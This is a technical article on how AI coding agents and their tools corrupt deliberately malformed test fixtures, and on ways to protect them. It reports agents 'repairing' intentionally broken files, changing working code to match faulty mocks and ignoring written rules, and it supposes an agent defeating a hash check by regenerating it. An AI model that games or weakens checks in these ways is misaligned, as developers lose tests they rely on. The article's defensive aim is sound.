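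Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also ignores the difference between curly and straight quotes when it searches for a passage. According to the blog post *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, it then converts straight quotes in the new text back to the file's curly style. This would preserve the fault in the curly-quote fixture, even if the agent meant to correct it. A fixture that opens a string with a curly quote and closes it with a straight one might be harder to preserve, since there is no single style to restore. The post's account of quotes doesn't show how Claude Code treats older encodings or line endings.

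### What users found in Cursor

Bug reports can show that a tool has changed bytes, and the better ones narrow down how. They can't show how often this happens, because users rarely report an edit that went well, and several reports may describe the same bug. Nearly all the reports below involve ordinary source code or documents. Applying them to fixtures is an inference, though the tools presumably save a file in a test folder the same way as any other.

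Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has the longest record of these bugs. Its staff merged several reports from early 2026 into one forum thread, *Cursor AI edits corrupt Windows-1252 encoding in C++ projects*. Two other reports have their own threads, *Agent edits strip UTF-8 BOM encoding, corrupting builds* and *Agent Write/StrReplace tools encode non-ASCII content as GBK*.

| Cursor version | Build date (2026) | Problem after an agent's edit |
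|---|---|---|
| 2.3.35 | 13 January | Garbled accents in Windows-1252 files |
| 2.4.22 | 26 January | CRLF line endings lost after a restart |
| 2.4.27 | 31 January | Garbled accents in Windows-1252 files, and missing byte order marks |
| 2.4.31 | 8 February | Missing byte order marks |
| 3.2.16 | 28 April | New Chinese text saved as GBK |

A C++ developer asked Cursor's agent to remove a single line from a file, and the edit garbled accented letters throughout it. The file was in Windows-1252, an older encoding for Western European languages that uses one byte per character. The letter ç is the byte E7 in Windows-1252 but C3 A7 in UTF-8, and a program reading those two bytes as Windows-1252 displays Ã§. Cursor's staff confirmed that the agent saved every file as UTF-8, whatever encoding the user had set. They gave the same explanation in *It changed the file encoding format, causing the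 text to become garbled*, where the user's file was in GBK, an older encoding for Chinese.

Converting the file back usually reverses this kind of change, provided the tool decoded the original correctly. For an encoding fixture, though, the immediate effect is the same as that of a replacement character. If the byte E7 was there to make the file invalid UTF-8, saving it as C3 A7 removes the fault. Chromium's `utf16-bom.json` could also become an ordinary UTF-8 file, and its test would then fail.

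The staff advised users to go back to version 2.3.41 because some users had not seen the problem in the 2.3 series. But one of the merged reports describes the same damage in 2.3.35, so that series may not have been safe.

Another user had to restore the byte order mark in 102 files over six months because a company's own compiler required it. Cursor's staff promised a fix in version 2.5. Users then reported encoding damage in 2.5, but at least one of them was working on an old Delphi program, where the problem was probably Windows-1252 encoding rather than a missing byte order mark. Their posts don't establish whether 2.5 stopped removing the marks.

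A fixture can lose its byte order mark without any test failing. JSON parsers may either ignore the mark or treat it as an error. Suppose a project's parser ignores it, and a fixture consisting of the mark and `{}` checks that. If an edit removes the mark, the parser accepts `{}` and the test still passes but no longer checks how the parser handles the mark. Reviewers can also easily miss the change. A reader commenting on The Old New Thing (2024), a Microsoft developer's blog, complained that his comparison tool did not treat a changed encoding or an added or missing mark as a change in itself.

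The line-ending problem has a different cause. Cursor stored its own copy of a file after the agent's edit. The agent then ran a command that restored the CRLF endings, but when the user restarted the editor, Cursor overwrote the file with its stored copy. Staff confirmed this explanation. Clicking "Keep All" to accept the agent's changes sometimes prevented the overwrite. The user had already staged the correct version for a commit when the file changed, so a byte comparison immediately after the edit would have found nothing wrong.

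### Text that Cursor saved in the wrong encoding

In April 2026, the problem was reversed. Cursor 3.2.16 saved new text in GBK although the user had set UTF-8 everywhere. The user asked the agent to write three Chinese characters and then inspected the file:

```
expected (UTF-8)   E9 94 80 E5 94 AE E5 8D 95
found (GBK)        CF FA CA DB B5 A5
```

In this report, the user ran two controls. In the first, a Python script wrote the same characters correctly from the same command line, which ruled out the remote computer and its settings as the cause. In the second, the agent inserted English text into a file that already contained Chinese, and the existing Chinese bytes survived. The fault therefore affected new text passing from the model to the disk and didn't come from re-encoding the whole file. The second control didn't use a file with invalid bytes, so it doesn't show that a malformed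 fixture would survive.

In *After the file is written to the workspace, the actual file content*, a user had hundreds of unreadable files. Cursor's staff said the encoding detector had picked up GBK from the system or from existing files, then used it for new ones. An agent trying to create a valid UTF-8 fixture in Chinese would produce an invalid one this way, since GBK byte pairs such as CF FA cannot occur in UTF-8.

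Text can also change because the tool displays it to the model incorrectly. In *Unicode on Windows is glitching*, posted no later than August 2026, a user describes a computer set to Windows-1251, an older encoding for Cyrillic. Cursor showed the model a garbled sequence in place of a long dash. When the model repeated the sequence in an edit, Cursor saved a plain hyphen. Text outside the edit was unaffected, which made the damage easy to overlook. A fixture that tests unusual punctuation could lose that punctuation in the same way, even if the model copies exactly what it is shown.

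These problems still existed in July 2026. In *Bug Report*, a Windows 10 user found that Chinese text was garbled or turned into replacement characters, although the same text saved correctly from the command line. Staff replying in *The cursor generated the plan.md file* called the damage to non-English characters a known bug and had no date for a fix.

### A Japanese character cut in half

Google's coding tool Antigravity has damaged files by editing the wrong place. In *The replace_file_content tool corrupts the conversation*, a user called manteins describes asking version 2.1.4 to replace lines 264 to 275 of a long Japanese document. The tool changed text around line 101 instead, and one end of the edit split the three-byte character 性 (E6 80 A7), leaving a fragment that was invalid UTF-8.

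The user found 12 errors in four sessions that crashed the agent, and one case in which the tool reported success but left replacement characters in the file. The problem occurred with both Gemini and Claude models, which suggests the tool was at fault. The thread contains no fix. Google's staff could not reproduce the problem and asked for a sample file, which the user could not share because the documents were confidential.

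The tool may have counted its position in characters but cut the file in bytes. Japanese characters generally take three bytes each in UTF-8, so in mostly Japanese text the cut would land a little over a third of the way to its target. This fits the line numbers, since line 101 is 38% of the way to line 264, but it is a guess, and a single edit is little evidence for it.

This kind of damage adds a fault to a good file, but it can also keep a malformed fixture from testing what it was meant to test. Many parsers stop at the first error, so if a stray edit leaves a broken character near the start of a fixture, the parser never reaches the deliberate fault further down. The test still passes because the parser still rejects the file.

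### Codex and PowerShell

Codex can edit files by running commands instead of using `apply_patch`, and on Windows it often uses PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line program. In *Codex VSCode*, a user reports that nearly every second task had begun to corrupt code because the agent read and wrote files with PowerShell commands. By default, the older PowerShell 5.1 reads a UTF-8 file without a byte order mark as if it were in the computer's traditional encoding, often Windows-1252.

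An edit tool can corrupt text when it reads and writes a file in different encodings. The letter é is C3 A9 in UTF-8. If a tool reads those bytes as Windows-1252, it gets the two characters Ã©, and saving them as UTF-8 produces four bytes, C3 83 C2 A9. Each repetition makes the text longer and harder to recover. In one case, a user asked a model to fix the damage, and it wrote more conversion scripts that made the damage worse. A script that converts every file in a project would also change fixtures whose unusual encoding is deliberate.

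Other users saw the problem again with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In *Incorrect Cyrillic rendering in Codex Agent on Windows*, one user stopped it by setting PowerShell and Python to use UTF-8 throughout. This works for ordinary text but does not preserve invalid bytes. Preserving those still requires a tool that copies the file without decoding it.

Sometimes the garbled display prevents an edit. A user in *Codex on Windows* found that when PowerShell showed Turkish text incorrectly and the model copied it into a patch, `apply_patch` reported that it could not find the expected lines. The source code produces this error when every matching attempt has failed. The failed edit lost the user time but left the file intact.

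### Which written rules can help

Many of these users gave the agent written rules to prevent the damage, but a rule can only work if it concerns something the model controls. In Cursor, other software chose the encoding after the model finished writing, so telling the model to write UTF-8 had no effect. Cursor's staff said this was expected.

A rule to check the file afterwards is more likely to work, but it can still fail. The user who reported missing byte order marks in version 2.4.31 maintains a tool that builds Microsoft Access databases from hundreds of source files, and one missing mark can break the build. The rules told the agent to verify the mark after every edit, and a script could restore it. The agent did not follow the rules consistently, and builds still broke regularly. The user saw this with several models, including Claude Opus 4.5. If the file were a test fixture, a missed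 check might not break a build, so it could go unnoticed.

Codex chooses its own PowerShell commands, so a rule against them addresses the cause. The user who proposed such a rule warned that the model sometimes did not follow it, while another user found that it had worked so far. Git and editor settings offer some protection that does not depend on the model, although Cursor's agent did not use the editor's encoding settings.

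Agents sometimes detect the damage themselves. One Cursor user quotes an agent that noticed broken accents in a file it had just saved, discarded that version, and rewrote the file using another method. That was the right response for a document, but an agent that has learned to expect encoding damage from its tools may mistake the FF in the nine-byte fixture for the same damage and repair the file.

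A tool that refuses to edit files it cannot decode avoids changing them silently, but it leaves the agent looking for a way around the refusal. In *bug: search_replace tool is struggling to edit files in shift-jis encoding*, kord2003 reports that Mistral Vibe, a coding agent from the French company Mistral, would not edit files in Shift-JIS, an older Japanese encoding. The agent first claimed that it could handle the encoding, then explained that its edit tool expected UTF-8. The user had already asked whether converting the files to UTF-8 would help. Conversion may be sensible for ordinary source code, but converting an encoding fixture would remove the fault it was made to contain.

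## What repository histories record

A version-control history records every committed change to a fixture, with its date and author. Unlike the benchmark runs that Goel and colleagues examined, this history covers agents' work on real projects. Two studies from 2026 counted how often that work involves test files, but neither looked for malformed fixtures.

### Commits that change test files

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits made in 2025. The commits came from 2,168 repositories, written mainly in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, that contained configuration files for a coding agent. A commit counted as an agent's if its author or co-author field named an agent, such as Claude or Copilot. Of the 48,563 agent commits, 23% added or changed a test file, compared with 13% of the other commits.

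The agent label appears to be reliable where it is present, since Hora and Robbes checked 500 labelled commits by hand and found no mistakes. But a developer can commit an agent's work under their own name alone, so the "other" group probably includes some agent commits. The percentages also aren't adjusted for commit size, and commits that change many files are more likely to include a test.

Hora and Robbes counted a file as a test file if it had a name such as `test_parser.py` or `parser.spec.ts`, or if its folder path contained the letters "test". A broken file at `tests/data/broken.json` would count, but the same file at `fixtures/broken.json` would not. Anything in a folder called `latest` would count by accident. The 23% also combines additions with changes, so it doesn't distinguish a commit that adds ten new tests from one that closes a bracket in an old fixture.

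The study examined the contents of test files only to find mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, such as a fake file reader that returns ready-made data. Agents added mocks in 36% of their test commits, compared with 26% for other commits. This suggests another way to lose a malformed fixture. If an agent replaces the code that reads the file with a mock, the file stays intact but the test no longer uses it. The study did not measure how often that happens.

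### Performance fixes and regenerated output

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied only performance fixes. They selected 1,262 of them from 71,677 pull requests (proposed changes that a maintainer can merge or reject) by six agents. Of the 1,259 fixes with file data, 472 (37%) changed at least one test or benchmark file. Qi and colleagues cite 15% for human-written performance fixes, but that figure comes from different projects.

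| Agent | Fixes that change a test file | Test files touched | Edited | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 47% | 786 | 57% | 36% | 5% |
| Codex | 31% | 853 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Devin | 29% | 133 | 44% | 29% | 27% |
| Cursor, Claude Code and Jules | 37% | 451 | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| All | 37% | 2,223 | 69% | 24% | 6% |

Edits and removals matter most for existing fixtures, since adding a file normally leaves the old ones unchanged. But three very large fixes out of the 472 distort the totals. Together they touched 515 test files, almost a quarter of all the files in the table, and two of them account for 76 of the 123 removals. The typical fix that changed tests touched only one or two test files.

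Most of the test files that Codex edited were golden files, which hold a program's expected output, in mochilang/mochi, the repository of a programming language. In one pull request, Codex gave the language separate instructions for different number types. The only test change was to rename instructions in six golden files, for example from `Add` to `AddInt`. The new output was correct, so regenerating the files was reasonable. Going by the totals, golden files like these could make up between a quarter and a half of all the edited test files in the study.

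Qi and colleagues also identified test files by path, but two people then read each change and a third settled disagreements. They recorded whether the tests checked the program's behaviour or its speed, reproduced the original problem, or had only been adapted to the new code. "Adaptation" covers renamed symbols and updated snapshots, and appeared in 30% of the fixes that changed tests. If an agent repaired a fixture and regenerated its golden file, the change would probably be classed as adaptation.

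A separate experiment in the study gives a better idea of how useful unusual test inputs are. Qi and colleagues took 30 merged fixes, generated extra tests for the changed lines, and ran the code from before and after each fix. Fourteen of the fixes changed behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention, on inputs their own tests never reached. One fix to a Java library replaced a simple search with a faster one, which missed a key if the program had added the keys in descending order. An old fixture with keys in that order could have exposed the bug. The 30 fixes were not a random sample, and the experiment did not focus on malformed inputs, so the result doesn't show how often fixes to parsers cause such changes.

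### How a history could reveal repairs

Both studies show that agents often work in test folders. To find repairs of malformed fixtures, a researcher would have to compare the contents of files:

1. Select agent commits by their author and co-author fields.
2. Take each changed data file in a test or corpus folder, in its old and new versions.
3. Parse both versions, and keep the files that were invalid before the commit and valid after it.
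4. Check whether the fault was deliberate, using the file's name, the test that reads it, and any later commit that restored the old bytes.

Searching a repository's history for fixtures that changed from invalid to valid would catch a corrected quote in Servo's `malformed_json.json`. It would miss an agent that reduces the five commas in `{"id":0,,,,,}` to four, because both versions are invalid. It would also miss changes to files that are valid but deliberately odd, such as one with its keys in the wrong order.

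Restored files are the clearest evidence, because a maintainer has confirmed that the fault belonged there. They are also a biased sample, since maintainers are most likely to restore a fixture when a test fails and would rarely restore one whose repair caused no failure. An agent that repairs a file, sees a test fail and undoes the change may commit nothing. Many projects also combine all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it, which removes both the repair and its reversal from the main history. A count of restorations would therefore be a poor measure of how often agents make the mistake.

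### JSON comments removed as errors

A commit from June 2026 shows how a repair can look in a real history, although the files it names are not fixtures. The repository belongs to CleverAgents, a project that develops software for building agents. Its page for CleverAgents' *Testing Tools Examples* (2026) displays a commit by an account called HAL9000, dated 14 June and titled "fix pre-commit hook failures". According to the message, the commit did the following:

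- removed "invalid JS-style // comments" from `devcontainer.json`
- removed more than 90 trailing commas from `opencode.json`
- applied automatic whitespace fixes to more than 100 files

An agent probably wrote the commit. Reviews of an earlier pull request, HAL9000 (2026), *fix(security): fix file_tools.py validate_path startswith bypass #7478*, are signed "Automated by CleverAgents Bot". In one, the reviewer explains that it could not submit a formal review because its login belonged to the account that had opened the pull request. A separate implementation note in the CleverAgents repository has the same signature and names an agent, "implementation-worker". A person could still have used the HAL9000 account, and the commit message does not identify a model.

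The comments were probably not a mistake. `devcontainer.json` describes a ready-made programming environment, and its specification defines the format as JSON with comments. A strict JSON checker rejects those comments, but the tools that normally read the file accept them. Removing them let the file pass the hook but lost whatever they explained. The project could instead have configured the hook to skip that file. The trailing commas are harder to judge, because a format that allows comments does not necessarily allow trailing commas.

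The same kind of change could damage a malformed fixture. The commit message does not list the 100 or more files with whitespace changes, so it is unclear whether any of them was a fixture. It is also unclear whether the changes lasted. The message mentions a pull request with 35 commits, probably freemo's *fix(security): fix file_tools.py validate_path startswith bypass #7478*. That pull request was closed without being merged.

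### Security tests with the wrong input or result

The two pull requests also contain negative tests that may not test what their names describe. Both concern a sandbox, a folder that an agent's file tools must not leave. The old code checked only whether a requested path began with the same characters as the sandbox's path, so if the sandbox was `/tmp/sandbox`, it wrongly allowed `/tmp/sandbox-evil/secret.txt`, which is in a different folder. The new code compares whole folder names.

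HAL9000 added a test that requests `../sandbox-evil/secret.txt` and requires an error. An automated review found that the test's sandbox might have a random name, such as `/tmp/tmpABCXYZ`. The old code would then also reject the request, because the two paths begin differently, so the test would pass with or without the fix. The test can reproduce the bug only if the other folder's name starts with the sandbox's name.

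The reviewer did not block the change over this. Another automated review concluded that the same test exercised the attack correctly. HAL9000 merged the pull request on 15 May 2026. The test was new, but a fixture that stays invalid after a repair has the same weakness.

The larger pull request from freemo has a more obvious fault. A test called `test_dotdot_traversal_rejected` requests a file outside the sandbox, then requires the request to succeed, with the comment "no error raised". Automated reviewers caught the contradiction and asked for the opposite assertion. The pull request changed 62 files, although the security fix needed changes to only two production files. It is not clear whether a person or an agent wrote the test. The contradiction was easy to spot because the correct result was in the test's name.

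### Formatters, hooks and Git

Long before coding agents existed, software changed test files regardless of what they were meant to test. Git, the most widely used version-control system, can replace CRLF line endings with LF when a developer commits a text file, and convert LF to CRLF when someone retrieves the file on Windows. Its documentation warns that Git cannot recreate a file that originally mixed the two. Suppose a new fixture has one line of each kind, to test whether a checker detects the mixture. After conversion, both lines end in LF in the repository, and everyone who retrieves the file gets consistent line endings.

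Go's developers turned off line-ending conversion for their whole repository, so that contributors get the same bytes on every system. Python's developers turned it off only for selected test data, including files for East Asian encodings, email messages and XML. Go's setting also protects fixtures that nobody has recognised as depending on exact bytes, which Python's would miss.

Whitespace hooks cause similar problems. The two usual hooks remove trailing spaces and make each non-empty file end with exactly one line break. Most JSON fixtures would survive, but one that contains only line breaks would become an empty file, and a test that requires the parser to reject it would still pass. The hooks would also remove the faults in Servo's `wrong_space.rs`, but its test would then fail.

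Developers usually address this with a list of files the hook must skip, but the list can have gaps. One public configuration stops the trailing-space hook from changing saved snapshots but lets the end-of-file hook run on them. Another protects recorded web responses from a hook that replaces curly quotes with straight ones. That hook would make the curly-quote fixture valid JSON, as Codex's lenient matching could. Developers may add an exclusion list after an accident or as a precaution, so the list is evidence that they knew of the risk, but not that any files were damaged.

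These settings protect fixtures when an agent runs a project's hooks in the normal way, but not when it runs the formatter directly on a whole folder or creates a new fixture in a place the list does not cover.

### Little scrutiny for opaque files

A reviewer might notice a damaged fixture before it reaches the main branch, but many agent changes get little visible review. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the person running the agent usually opens the pull request and often merges it too. Qi and colleagues found 306 such fixes, 209 of which were merged within an hour by the person who opened the pull request. No human commented on 97% of those 209. Someone may have read the changes without commenting, but there is little evidence that a second person reviewed them.

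Binary fixtures are harder to review than source code because Git normally reports only that the old and new versions differ. The backdoor found in 2024 in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, took advantage of this. That February, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan added several compressed test files, including one called `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz`. The project's notes described it as three compressed streams with corruption in the middle one, which is a sensible fixture for a decompression program.

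Swapping tabs with spaces and hyphens with underscores reversed the corruption and turned the file into valid compressed data, which contained a script. Code hidden in the release packages performed the swap during the build. The script then extracted a malicious program from a second test file, `good-large_compressed.lzma`. On some Linux systems, this gave the attacker a way in through SSH, the standard tool for remote logins.

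Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in late March while investigating why SSH logins were using too much processor time. He pointed out that no test in the first affected release used the two files, so running the tests could not have revealed anything wrong with them.

The attack was deliberate, and Jia Tan had permission to change the repository directly, so it is poor evidence of how often reviewers miss an agent's honest mistake. It does show how hard such files are to check. On 9 March, Jia Tan replaced both test files, explaining that the originals had used random data from one machine and that the new ones came from a fixed seed, which would make them reproducible. Nobody could check that explanation without the program that supposedly generated the files.

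## Ways to mark and check deliberately broken files

An agent that finds a broken test file can repair it, leave it alone, or report the fault and ask what to do. Developers disagree about which should be the default, partly because some test data is broken by accident.

Faulty test data can do a project a lot of harm, which is the best argument for repairing it. In the Cursor forum thread *Agent/Model issues understanding the proper...precedence with unit test fixes*, a user reports that badly designed mocks made tests of login code fail, and the agent changed the working code to match the mocks. The user wants agents to try fixing the mocks first. *The Test Suite Was the Incident* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a night when brittle fixtures caused 49 failed test runs on a shared server. The pull requests that failed had nothing wrong with them. An agent told never to edit test data could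 not have solved either problem.

The argument for leaving fixtures alone is that a wrong repair is harder to notice than a missed one. An accidental fault in a file that should be valid normally makes a test fail, but every test may keep passing after an agent repairs a file that should be malformed. Microsoft (2026) recommends firm prohibitions where mistakes would be serious, such as a rule against modifying files under `infra/production` without an explicit deployment task. A similar rule for a fixture folder would still let a developer ask for a repair.

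Asking first avoids both mistakes, as long as someone is there to answer. The Rust project's *Agent instructions* require agents to pause or stop at many points. For example, an agent must not write the expected error messages in test snapshots by hand. A person has to write the new message in the source code first. The agent then runs the test to see the mismatch, regenerates the snapshot with the project's command and inspects the diff. The rule is about who writes the text, but inspecting the diff could also help an agent notice that an expected error had disappeared. An agent working overnight has nobody to ask, but it can leave the file alone and report the fault when it finishes.

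An agent can often use test results to decide whether to repair a broken file. If the tests that read the file pass, the agent has little reason to change it. If one of them was already failing before the agent started, the file may be broken by accident, and repairing it is reasonable. CleverThis' *Test fixer*, a definition for an agent that handles failing tests, has the agent update a test that is out of date and fix the code when a test exposes a bug. Neither case covers a test that fails because of faulty data.

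### Clues in one ambiguous file

Suppose an agent finds a file called `tests/data/settings-old.json` that contains `{"retries": 3,}`, with a trailing comma.

The name doesn't settle the matter, since "old" could mean an old format that allowed such commas or just a file that nobody has updated. The folder suggests an accident, because the other files in it are all valid. The agent then searches for the file name and finds this test, which passes:

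```python
def test_old_settings():
    assert load_settings("settings-old.json") == {"retries": 3}
```

The test passes with the trailing comma in the file, which means that the project's loader accepts trailing commas. This file may be the only test of that behaviour, and deleting the comma would stop it from testing that. The deletion looks safe because the test seems to need ordinary valid data and would still pass.

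The commit history is the best remaining clue. If a settings file with a trailing comma arrived in a commit titled "Accept trailing commas in version 1 settings", the comma is deliberate. If the comma was left behind when someone deleted the setting after it, it is probably an accident. Some systems give an agent a copy of the repository without the older commits. If the agent can't check the history for that reason, it should leave the comma in place and mention it.

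Sometimes only a folder's name shows that a file is broken on purpose. Riteway, a JavaScript testing tool, has two configuration files with the same name. According to Riteway's *Test Fixtures*, one is valid and the other, in a folder called `invalid-registry`, is deliberately broken. A folder's description can mislead. ascfix, a program that repairs text diagrams, has a `dirty/` folder that its *Test Data Directory* describes as "Malformed inputs requiring repair". The tests need those inputs to stay malformed. If an agent took the description as a request and repaired the files, the tests would no longer check whether ascfix can repair them.

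### What each measure prevents

Developers can make the intention clearer, or store the fault where an agent is less likely to damage it.

| Measure | Repair | Copying slip | Re-encoding | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, comments and README files | Discourages it | No effect | No effect | Someone has to keep the notes current |
| Instructions for agents | Discourages it | Helps if the agent copies files by command | Helps if the agent avoids its edit tool | Longer input for every task |
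| Git attributes and formatter exclusions | Prevents only repairs prompted by a hook | No effect | Prevents changes by Git and formatters | The list can have gaps |
| Faults built in test code | Discourages it | Helps with long runs | Prevents it | Impractical for large files |
| Corpus outside the repository | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it | Tests need a download |

The last row assumes that the agent can't write to the place where the corpus is stored.

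### Names, comments and README files

An agent is least likely to miss a clue in the file name, because it needs the name to open the file. For example, `n_object_trailing_comma.json` includes the fault in its name, and anyone who knows the `n_` prefix can tell that a parser should reject the file.

A README has room to explain why a file is broken. Riteway's README describes `no-command-agent-config.json` as a configuration without the required `command` field, used to test how the program handles that error. The explanation is useful because the file is valid JSON, so a syntax check alone would not show an agent that the file is deliberately broken.

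JSON doesn't allow comments, and in formats that do, adding one can move the error to a different position. A comment saying that the file is deliberately broken is therefore safer in the test that reads the file. An agent that repairs the file without looking at the test will miss the comment, and it may miss the README too. READMEs are usually Markdown files, and in *I tried to prove agent readiness saves tokens*, a blog post about a 52-run experiment, one remote agent never opened any Markdown file. No experiment seems to have measured whether names or comments stop agents from repairing fixtures.

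### Instructions in AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md

An instruction file is more likely to reach the model. According to *Agent READMEs* (2025), a study of what these files contain, tools such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot load them at the start of a session. Most agents read AGENTS.md, but Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, which can import AGENTS.md with a single line.

For malformed fixtures, a few sentences are probably enough:

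```
Files in tests/invalid/ are broken on purpose. Do not fix, format or retype them.
Copy or move them with cp or git mv.
If a test that reads one of them fails, stop and report it. Do not change the assertion.
```

The first line addresses repair, the second addresses copying errors and re-encoding, and the third makes an agent less likely to hide a repair by changing the test.

Developers can limit such rules to the relevant files. php-league-commonmark's *Testing Guide* is a CLAUDE.md file inside the project's test folder, and GitHub's *Testing automation* shows a Copilot instruction file that applies only to Python test files. A rule limited to test code might not load when an agent opens a JSON fixture, so its file pattern has to include the data files.

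*Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) lists files that need special handling among the topics an AGENTS.md can cover. But real instruction files that mention deliberately invalid fixtures are hard to find. The closest example is the Rust project's instructions for its code-editor support, which require that malformed syntax not crash ordinary features. They also tell agents to follow the conventions of the nearest fixtures. An agent could infer from this that broken code in a test may be deliberate, but the instructions don't mention leaving it alone.

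The gap may exist partly because developers add rules after something goes wrong. systemd's *AGENTS.md* asks contributors to add an instruction only if they have seen an agent make that mistake. This keeps the file short, but it leaves out mistakes nobody sees, such as repairs to a deliberately broken file that make no test fail.

### How well agents follow instruction files

Experiments on instruction files have mostly measured whether agents complete more tasks. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. Files written by a model raised costs by 23% on these tasks without raising the success rate.

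These results don't count against using such a file to protect fixtures, because an agent can solve a task and still damage a malformed file. Whether agents obey the instructions is more relevant, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that they generally do. Agents used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention uv are also set up to use it, which may explain part of the difference. Using a recommended tool is also easier than leaving a file broken when a repair seems necessary.

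A closer match is a warning in one of the repositories studied in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026). Khatri compared runs with no instruction file, with the whole file in the model's input, and with project notes the agent could look up when it needed them. The comparison covered 288 scored runs of Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks. Neither form of guidance had a measurable effect on success, though the study was too small to detect even fairly large effects reliably.

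The instruction file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with the whole file, and 1.67 times when it could look up the same text. The comparison covers only four tasks, so the difference could be chance, and Codex did not become faster with the warning. Even if the warning reduced Claude Code's use of the full suite, it did not prevent it, and a malformed fixture needs stronger protection because a single repair is enough to remove the fault.

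In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) tested a 12-line file on a single project with GitHub Copilot CLI. The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format, published the results. The agent did each of two tasks five times with the file and five times without it.

| Median change with AGENTS.md | Adding a small function | Adding a command across two files |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 27% lower | 9–10% lower |
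| Credits used | 24% lower | 9–10% lower |
| Size of the diff | 26% smaller | not reported |

Griffiths attributes the smaller diffs to an instruction to keep changes within the task, which stopped the agent from adding unrequested defensive code. The sample is small, and an earlier comparison with only one run per condition found the opposite on the second task, where the file appeared to make the agent 44% slower.

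The project also had files that agents were not supposed to edit, but no run edited them, with or without the instructions. The experiment therefore can't show whether the instructions protected them. The ten runs without instructions produced no forbidden edits, but the true rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Testing a rule about malformed fixtures would require many more runs, on tasks that give the agent a reason to repair such a fixture.

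Griffiths calls AGENTS.md "guidance, not enforcement". The Cursor user's agents kept removing byte order marks despite written rules. A general request for small edits reduced over-editing in short functions without discouraging repairs, so a rule for fixtures has to state that the fault is deliberate.

### Git attributes and formatter exclusions

This line in a project's `.gitattributes` file turns off line-ending conversion for everything in the folder:

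```
tests/invalid/** -text
```

Formatters and hooks need their own exclusions, which would have protected any fixtures among the files CleverAgents changed with automatic whitespace fixes. Excluding a malformed file from a syntax hook also gives a coding agent one less reason to repair it.

The settings are easy to add, but each tool needs its own. A project with a formatter, a whitespace hook and a JSON checker needs three exclusions as well as the Git setting, and a new tool will change the files until someone adds a fourth. Keeping all malformed fixtures in one folder lets every exclusion use the same path. None of these settings affects an agent's edit tool.

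### Building the fault in test code

A test can create malformed bytes itself, so that no broken file exists on disk:

```python
INVALID_UTF8 = b'{"a":"\xff"}'
DEEP_NESTING = b"[" * 100_000
CUT_OFF = VALID_PNG[:40]
```

The first line produces the nine-byte fixture with the invalid byte FF. Its escape code survives re-encoding, as in Go's seed files, but a model can still miscopy or "correct" it. The second line means a model doesn't have to copy 100,000 brackets, and the third makes it obvious that the image is incomplete on purpose. Each fault is also next to its test, so an agent is more likely to see both.

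The method suits only faults that are short or easy to describe, and a test in another programming language can't read the value directly.

Fuzzers can supply the escaped form for small inputs. LLVM's guide to *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer, shows a program that crashes on the text "HI!". The fuzzer prints this input as the hexadecimal codes `0x48,0x49,0x21` and as `SEkh` in Base64, which represents any bytes as plain text. A developer can paste either version into a test. The Base64 version has nothing that looks like a typo for an agent to correct, but it also hides the fault from reviewers.

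### Keeping a corpus outside the repository

A project can keep its fuzz corpus outside the program's repository. libFuzzer, for example, takes the corpus folders as command-line arguments, so the project can store them in a separate repository or download them when fuzzing starts. An agent working on the program then has no seed files to edit.

When the corpus is stored apart from the code, their versions may not match. A developer who returns to an old version of the code may get the newest corpus, unless the project records which versions belong together. Tests that need the corpus also stop working offline. Regression seeds are therefore better kept with the code, where the ordinary tests can replay them, while a large exploration corpus can go elsewhere. Some tools already store the two separately. *Corpus and Regression Testing*, the guide to the JavaScript fuzzer Vitiate, describes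 a separate folder for seeds that developers add by hand.

### Checking the bytes with hashes

None of these measures shows whether a file has already changed. For that, a project can record a hash of each fixture. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's bytes, and in practice any accidental change produces a different one. On Linux, two commands are enough:

```
sha256sum tests/invalid/* > invalid.sha256   # once, after reviewing the files
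sha256sum --check invalid.sha256             # every time the tests run
```

The second command fails if any listed file is different or missing, so it detects all three kinds of damage. Removing one comma from `{"id":0,,,,,}` would make it fail. The command doesn't distinguish intentional changes from accidental ones, and it doesn't check new files until someone adds them to the list.

An agent can defeat the check by running the first command again, much as it might regenerate a snapshot. So the list needs protection that the agent doesn't control, such as a rule that a particular person must approve any change.

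libFuzzer builds hashes into file names. When it finds a crash, it saves the input under a name such as `crash-7a8dc3985d2a90fb6e62e94910fc11d31949c348`, in which the last 40 characters are the SHA-1 hash of the content. That file contains "HI!". If an agent changed it to "Hi!", the name would no longer match. libFuzzer names the inputs it adds to a corpus in the same way but doesn't compare names with contents when it loads them, so the project has to run that check itself. Files that developers named by hand, such as `crash-issue-41`, still need a separate list.

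### Checking that each file is still broken

A hash shows that a file changed but not whether its fault is still there. A second test can pass each fixture to a parser that the project did not write and require a particular error. This example uses Python's standard JSON parser:

```python
import json, pathlib, pytest

EXPECTED = {
    "malformed_json.json": ("Invalid control character at", 61),
    "unclosed_object.json": ("Expecting value", 4),   # contains {"":
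}

@pytest.mark.parametrize("name", EXPECTED)
def test_still_broken(name):
    data = pathlib.Path("tests/invalid", name).read_bytes()
    with pytest.raises(json.JSONDecodeError) as error:
        json.loads(data)
    assert (error.value.msg, error.value.pos) == EXPECTED[name]
```

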